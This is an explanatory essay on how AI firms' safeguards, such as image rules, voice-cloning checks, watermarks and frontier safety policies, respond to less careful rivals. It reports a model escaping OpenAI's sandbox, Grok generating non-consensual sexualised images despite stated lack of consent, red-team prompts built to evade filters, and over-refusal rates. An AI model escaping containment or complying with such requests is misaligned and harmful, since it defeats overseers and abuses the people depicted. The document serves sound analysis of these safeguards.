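None of these explanations mentions a rival. The requests from users were real. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes OpenAI on people who missed being able to try hairstyles on themselves and a surgeon who used DALL·E to show patients possible results.

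The timing fits more than one explanation. OpenAI announced the million DALL-E 2 invitations a month before Stable Diffusion's public release, so it was already expanding access quickly. It allowed face editing and dropped the waiting list within about five weeks of the release.

Private messages from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its leaders were watching Stability closely. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a 2022 exchange in which chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source plans did not go far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, objected to rushing out a release "at any cost" in response to a rumour that Stability was about to publish something similar. In October 2022, Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a small language model "before Stability or someone else does",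 according to an email reproduced by Willison (2026). He thought this would discourage similar releases and make it harder for new competitors to raise money.

These messages are good evidence that a less restricted rival influenced OpenAI's thinking about releases. But they concern open models and do not mention DALL·E's waiting list or its rules on faces. OpenAI also did not act on Altman's proposal at the time, and published no new open-weight language model until August 2025.

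### OpenAI's 2025 image policy

OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting any public figure. In March 2025, it let ChatGPT's new image generator depict adult public figures unless they opted out. The opt-out list does not protect a local politician who has never heard of it.

Jang (2025), who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the new policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a move from blanket refusals to preventing real harm. She argued that the company's staff should not decide which people were important enough to protect, and that broad restrictions prevent useful pictures from being made, a loss that nobody sees. In *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, The Decoder suspected that OpenAI had other reasons too, since the image generator in xAI's Grok 3 had almost no restrictions and political pressure on content moderation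 was growing. This is the news site's inference, and Jang did not mention xAI.

OpenAI kept some restrictions. According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new generator refused to imitate living artists by name and, at launch, to edit photos of children. The document also gives a rare measurement of how refusals affect acceptable requests. OpenAI tested the generator with thousands of prompts that outside testers had written to get round its rules. Filters alone let through a forbidden image in 4.5% of tests and wrongly blocked 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chatbot could also refuse, forbidden images got through in only 2.9% of tests, but the share of acceptable requests wrongly blocked rose to 14.4%.

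On prompts meant to reflect real use, the extra refusals made much less difference. Forbidden images fell from 7.1% to 6.8%, and wrongly blocked requests rose from 0.4% to 0.7%. A company that judged its safeguards only by hostile tests would overestimate how often they wrongly block ordinary users. OpenAI wrote and graded these tests.

### Who gained from the open release

Stable Diffusion appeared to attract many more users than DALL·E 2 in 2022, but Stability's and OpenAI's own services were closer in size. In October, Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, put Stable Diffusion's daily users at more than ten million across all channels, while OpenAI had announced more than one million users for DALL·E 2 the month before, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion startup Stability AI raises $101 million*. Mostaque's figure includes people using other companies' apps built on the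 model. Stability's own website had well over a million users.

The waiting list clearly held DALL·E back. When OpenAI removed the list, 1.5 million users were making two million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Five weeks later both numbers had doubled, according to its *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Some people on the list had presumably tried Stable Diffusion in the meantime, but no one counted how many.

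The early loss did not last. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* reports that 130 million people used OpenAI's new image generator in the week after its launch in March 2025. By then Stability had been through a financial crisis and Mostaque had resigned. In August 2026 Stability AI reported more than 350 million downloads of its Stable Diffusion models and described itself as a maker of tools for professional creatives. Free downloads spread the technology widely but brought in little money, so Stability did not profit the most even though it left out the restrictions.

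Stability also found that it could not easily add a safeguard later. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on pictures filtered to remove sexual material. Many users complained about the filter, and also that the new version was worse at imitating artists. They stayed with the earlier version, which they already had on their computers. Stability relaxed the filter within two weeks. The new version had lost users to Stability's own older one, which a company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent by switching the old version off.

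### LaMDA and ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a capable chatbot, in May 2021. In August 2022, it let a limited number of people try LaMDA through an app with a few fixed activities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free and without a waiting list, and it reached a million users in five days.

At a meeting soon afterwards, Google staff asked their bosses whether the company had missed its chance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean said Google had to be careful because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report cited in The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Chatbots could give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Entrepreneur reports that Dean said Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup".

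The executives gave this explanation when they needed to defend themselves, but other evidence supports it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the two engineers who founded Character.AI had left Google after it declined, partly over safety and fairness, to release their chatbot. Google may also have had a reason the executives didn't give, which is that a chatbot's single answer has less room for adverts than a search page. Its caution was largely about its own reputation, so it protected the company as well as users.

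ChatGPT's success changed how much risk Google would accept. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take and speed up its reviews. This is more direct evidence of a rival's influence than anything OpenAI has published about DALL·E. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February, and an advert for it contained a mistake about a space telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The reputational risk was real, although investors may have been reacting to more than the mistake.

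Google has since mostly caught up. PPC Land reported in October 2026 that its Gemini app, Bard's successor, had passed one billion monthly users. OpenAI had reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, which is a stricter measure, so ChatGPT was still ahead. Google could catch up because it had its own researchers and data centres, and could offer Gemini to people who already used Android and Google Search. A startup without these advantages might not have survived waiting as long.

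### Voice cloning

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI gave it only to a small group of partners, who had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the output. It did not set a date for a wider release.

Other companies were already selling voice cloning. ElevenLabs opened its service to the public in January 2023. Within days, users of the message board 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to read hateful texts, and ElevenLabs restricted cloning to paying customers. Payment leaves a record of who made a clone and also brings in revenue, so this safeguard cost ElevenLabs less than OpenAI's limits cost OpenAI.

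In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, used six products to try to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

| Product | What it asked of the user |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to clone the voice |
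| Descript | Read out and record a statement of consent |
| Resemble AI | A somewhat stronger check than a tickbox |

IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that even the stronger checks were not secure, and that Descript's was easy to bypass. The test used one person's voice, so it can show that a check can fail but not how often criminals exploit it. It also didn't cover what companies do after a voice has been cloned, such as tracing a fraudulent recording to an account.

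As with trackers, much of the harm falls on people who did not choose the product. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes a scam in which a criminal imitates someone's relative and asks for money.

OpenAI seems to have lost a share of this market by being cautious, and investors have rewarded ElevenLabs, which went ahead. ElevenLabs raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $11 billion. But it sells much besides cloned voices, including audiobook narration and customer-service agents, so its valuation doesn't show what a consent check would have cost it. OpenAI has moved towards selling the technology too. By early 2026 its developer documentation offered custom voices, but only to approved customers who supplied a recording of the speaker agreeing.

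### Grok's image tools

In late December 2025 X, formerly Twitter, added a button that let people alter any picture on the site by typing an instruction to Grok, without the consent of the person pictured. Users began asking Grok to put women into bikinis or more revealing clothing. xAI, which makes Grok, had set weak limits on altering photos of real people, and Grok often did what users asked. It posted its answers publicly, so the person pictured and everyone following the conversation could see the result immediately.

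The New York Times counted about 312,000 images made by Grok on X in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini. It counted 4.4 million in the next nine days, at least 41% of which probably sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so the figure for children is extrapolated from only about 100 pictures.

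Governments and the companies involved reacted within weeks.

| January 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | xAI | Restricted image requests in public replies on X to paying subscribers |
| 10th–11th | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12th | Ofcom | Opened an investigation of X |
| 14th | X | Said it would stop Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, and would block such images where they are illegal |
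| 16th | California's attorney general | Demanded that xAI stop producing illegal sexual images |
| 26th | European Commission | Opened proceedings against X under its online platform law |

Critics particularly objected to charging for the tool because it turned an abusive function into a benefit for subscribers. The later restrictions also had gaps. In tests that Reuters published in February, reporters asked Grok to make sexualised pictures of colleagues and warned it that the people had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 in a second round. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical requests. Grok's largest competitors already refused to undress real people, and they kept that safeguard when Grok went without it.

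Apple and Google kept X and Grok in their app stores, although three US senators asked them to remove the apps. NBC News later reported on a letter in which Apple told senators that it had privately rejected an update to Grok and warned that the app could be removed, before accepting a later version. In 2018, by contrast, Tumblr's app disappeared from Apple's store before the public knew why. This difference gives some support to Mullenweg's complaint that Apple treats large services more gently, though a private warning may also have brought changes faster than a removal would have.

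The scandal did not visibly drive Grok's users away. Reuters reported estimates from the data company Apptopia that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Its share had been 1.9% a year earlier, so Grok was already growing quickly before anyone used the new button, and X promotes it to a large audience. xAI also announced a $20 billion investment on 6 January, but investors had probably agreed to most of it before the scandal.

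### Laws on sexual images of real people

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image, and known copies of it, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The FTC enforces this requirement.

The law only partly addresses the Grok case. It applies to publishing an image, so it does not require a company to stop its tool from making one. Its definition of an intimate image covers nudity and sexual conduct, but many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis. A victim also has to find and report each image, and thousands of people may have seen it by then.

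Europe has gone further towards regulating the tools. In February 2026 a British law took effect that makes it an offence to create, or ask for, an intimate image of an adult without their consent. In May, EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that are meant to produce such images or child abuse material, or that lack reasonable measures to prevent them. Companies would have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban would legally require a safeguard that most large developers had adopted voluntarily.

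### Labels and watermarks

Labelling a picture as artificial helps against deception but does little for someone the picture humiliates. DALL·E 2 put a row of small coloured squares in the corner of its images from the start, but anyone could crop them out. Stable Diffusion's published code added an invisible watermark, which users could disable by changing one line.

Developers now mainly use two other methods. One is a signed record, attached to the file, of which tool made the picture and when. Most companies use a format called C2PA, after the industry group behind it, which Adobe, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. A screenshot does not include the record, and many websites delete it on upload. The other method is a watermark in the content itself, such as tiny changes to a picture's colours. The watermark can survive a screenshot, but usually only the developer's software can detect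 it.

Adobe attached C2PA records to pictures from its Firefly generator in March 2023, and Google introduced an invisible watermark, SynthID, that August. OpenAI added C2PA records to DALL·E 3 images in February 2024, about 11 months after Adobe. Images from its newer model also carry them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Large companies adopted the practice before any Western law required it, but not only by copying one another, because seven leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to build such systems. They also risked losing few customers, since few people choose an image generator for its lack of hidden data.

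Text is different because many people don't want others to know that a chatbot wrote their essay. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT's text, made by slightly changing how the model chose words, and had debated for two years whether to release it. In a survey OpenAI had commissioned, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI gave other reasons for hesitating, including that translation could remove the watermark and that watermarking might stigmatise people who write in a second language. The survey measured intentions, but it is a rare case of a company asking users how they would respond if a rival lacked a safeguard before deciding whether to adopt it.

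Google put a watermark in Gemini's text in 2024. In a live test on about 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and unmarked answers almost identically, which suggests the watermark did not make the writing worse. The test doesn't show whether students would leave Gemini over the watermark, because users weren't told which answers had one.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video so that software can detect it. The May agreement gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a real person, place or event, must also disclose it, with lighter rules for art and satire. The marking duty also covers open-weight models, although nobody can make a user keep the mark on a private copy.

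California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after legislators postponed it from January. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers pictures, video and sound but not text. Providers must embed a hidden record naming the company, the system and the time of creation, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool that detects their own output. Each day of a violation can cost $5,000. From January 2027, large social networks will have to show users the records they find and may not knowingly remove them. From the same date, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer generators that omit the hidden record.

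## AI developers' written policies on less careful rivals

Companies that restrict an image or voice generator rarely explain how much a competitor's behaviour influenced them. For the most dangerous capabilities, however, some developers have written safety policies that list the protections a model needs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have added clauses to theirs about what they will do if a rival is less careful.

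### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a company's published plan for preventing disasters caused by its most advanced models. It lists dangerous things a model might be able to do, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards the company must have in place by the time a model can do them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and it sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

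| Area | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does the laboratory work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
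| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

When a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI must protect it from theft. If the threshold is in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A model that reaches a Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

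### Copying the document and copying the protection

The policies spread from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months, and later to Meta. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that two of its new internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing risks, which is unusually direct evidence of copying.

It is harder to tell whether the protections spread too. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built similar classifiers. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology in July 2025. It may have been following Anthropic, or the two companies' models may have become dangerous enough to need such safeguards at about the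 same time.

Two companies with the same thresholds can also reach different verdicts on similar models. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Anthropic added the safeguards despite the uncertainty, while a less cautious company could have read the same results as permission to continue without them.

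Lawmakers have mostly copied the companies' practice of writing safety frameworks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company writes its own and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, also asks developers for a framework. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, although the AI Act's underlying duties still apply to the company.

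OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the EU's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond current law. The clauses about rivals are in the companies' own policies, so they show what each company promises voluntarily.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

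The reasoning is that the case for a safeguard weakens once people can get the same help elsewhere, because the safeguard then prevents less harm. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon and OpenAI's safeguards stop all of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards and 70 of them switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards still stop the other 30, who may not know about the rival's model or be able to run it.

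Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. If several companies adopted the same rule, and each only had to be somewhat more careful than the least careful developer, one reckless release could lower standards across the industry. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. The promise of a public acknowledgement is more useful to outsiders, because they would learn that a rival's behaviour had led OpenAI to change a safeguard.

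### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, whatever its competitors did. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

Anthropic also gave a reason that has little to do with losing customers. It said some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security capable of stopping the world's best state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A company that had promised to wait for such security might have to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this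 would defeat their purpose.

The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but does not promise to meet all the industry recommendations alone. An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors.

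| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
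| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third commitment is to copy a company that adopts safeguards first, but only if copying is affordable. The first two apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

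None of the three commits Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic added in April that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to. It also admits that it will often know too little about competitors to be sure which situation applies. A rival that keeps its safety work secret therefore makes it harder for Anthropic to justify a delay, even if that work is good.

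The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the policy's revision as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that others had taken seriously. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Promises that no company can keep are of little use, but a company that drops a promise when it becomes hard to keep gives rivals less reason to slow down in return for its next one.

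### OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays

Later in 2026, both companies slowed down more than their policies clearly required, starting with OpenAI. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reported that OpenAI was slowing both development and releases.

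*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies in September. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A training pause could have freed some of that power for existing customers, so safety may not have been the only benefit.

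On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

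StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on the technology. Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

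| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues while AI increasingly automates AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60–90 day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

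A six-week pretraining delay can set Anthropic back by only a few days, because its other research continues and can improve the methods used to train the delayed model. A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model. These figures come from the group's own model of AI progress, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The group also wants a much longer pause, so it has a reason to stress how little this one achieves.

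The estimates measure time, but Anthropic's stated aim was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later. The estimates also don't measure Anthropic's commercial losses. The release pause may matter more for its revenue, because customers who want a better model now can buy one from a competitor.

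### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI's first pause came three months before Anthropic's, so it cannot have been a response. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, but Amodei had his own reasons for concern. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligent AI should become relative to people. The proposal did not include a matching delay, and no other major developer appears to have announced one by 5 December, although five days is little time to change a training schedule.

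Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how employees, rather than customers, can lead rivals to copy safeguards. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was why, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, a safeguard that customers ignore could still spread because it helps a company hire scarce researchers.

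Amodei names no practice or company, so outsiders cannot check how often this works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters. He also argues that a company that leads in order to set an example encourages others to race on capabilities. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

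### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot restricted a model instead of delaying one, removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's cyber capabilities and counts this as a sign that leading Chinese companies are taking safety more seriously.

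Removing the material during training makes sense for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off a separate filter. A skilled user could still undo the protection by retraining the model on the missing material. Removing the material also affects defenders, who need many of the same skills to find flaws before criminals do, so Moonshot could lose customers who wanted the model for security work.

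Other Chinese companies took different precautions around the same time. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations, and that DeepSeek hired an outside organisation to test whether a model could escape human control. Zhipu released a model's weights in stages after security reviews, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6% (about 31) came with a developer's safety report.

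These steps suggest a wider change, but none involved removing training material, which Moonshot had done. The Chinese government was planning AI legislation and had added loss of control to its safety guidance in September. The companies may have been responding to the government more than to one another, and Alibaba could also earn more by selling access to a closed model.

### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

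Critics argue that large American developers want safety rules because the rules would hold back cheaper competitors. In September, Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, published an essay in which its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading companies of trying to form a cartel. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them, setting the pace of progress and asking for exemptions from competition law.

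Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the American financial regulator gave official status to three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. The agencies charged the companies whose bonds they rated, and 25 years later there were still only three. They then gave top ratings to the risky mortgage investments behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

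The precedents show how safety rules can shut out competitors, but whether they do depends on their design. A regulator could publish its criteria, admit new evaluators and stop developers from choosing their own inspectors. Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, because it is a smaller company that would have to follow rules shaped by its larger competitors.

The timing also supports the critics' case. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their advantage. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that leading companies need to stop customers from moving to open-weight models, which some people also consider safer. The economics of raising rivals' costs would predict this motive.

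Anthropic can reply that it asked for regulation long before these competitors became a serious threat. Amodei testified to the US Senate in favour of it in July 2023, and says Anthropic has kept arguing for it despite accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company bends rules to its own benefit. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary paperwork. Its delay hurt Anthropic first, and a company interested only in burdening its rivals would have little reason to accept that. But Amodei also supports restricting chip exports to China, which would directly hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. His reason is national security, but such a policy can also help Anthropic.

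Whether a rule favours closed models depends on what it requires. Moonshot showed that an open-weight developer can remove dangerous training material, so a rule about training data need not favour closed models. A rule requiring developers to monitor every user would heavily favour closed models, because an open-weight developer cannot see who is running its model.

### What outsiders can verify

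Published policies show what companies intend, or want others to think they intend. Some promises are deliberately loose. Anthropic, for example, describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments. Outsiders can check some claims of restraint more easily than others.

| Claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has paused general releases | Whether new models appear |
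| Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking ability | How well the published model does on hacking tests, but not how well it would otherwise have done |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks | Very little without help from insiders |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Very little without help from insiders |

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That is reasonable for an outright lie, but a real delay that also happened to suit the company's schedule would be much harder to expose.

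Anthropic publishes long reports on its models' risks but removes some passages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review that checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures made its models safer.

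As a remedy, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check training dates and internal use of models, which other outsiders cannot see. Mills reports that some people distrust such evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share funders with AI companies. Gomez made a similar objection to the credit-rating agencies, which depended on the companies they were supposed to judge.
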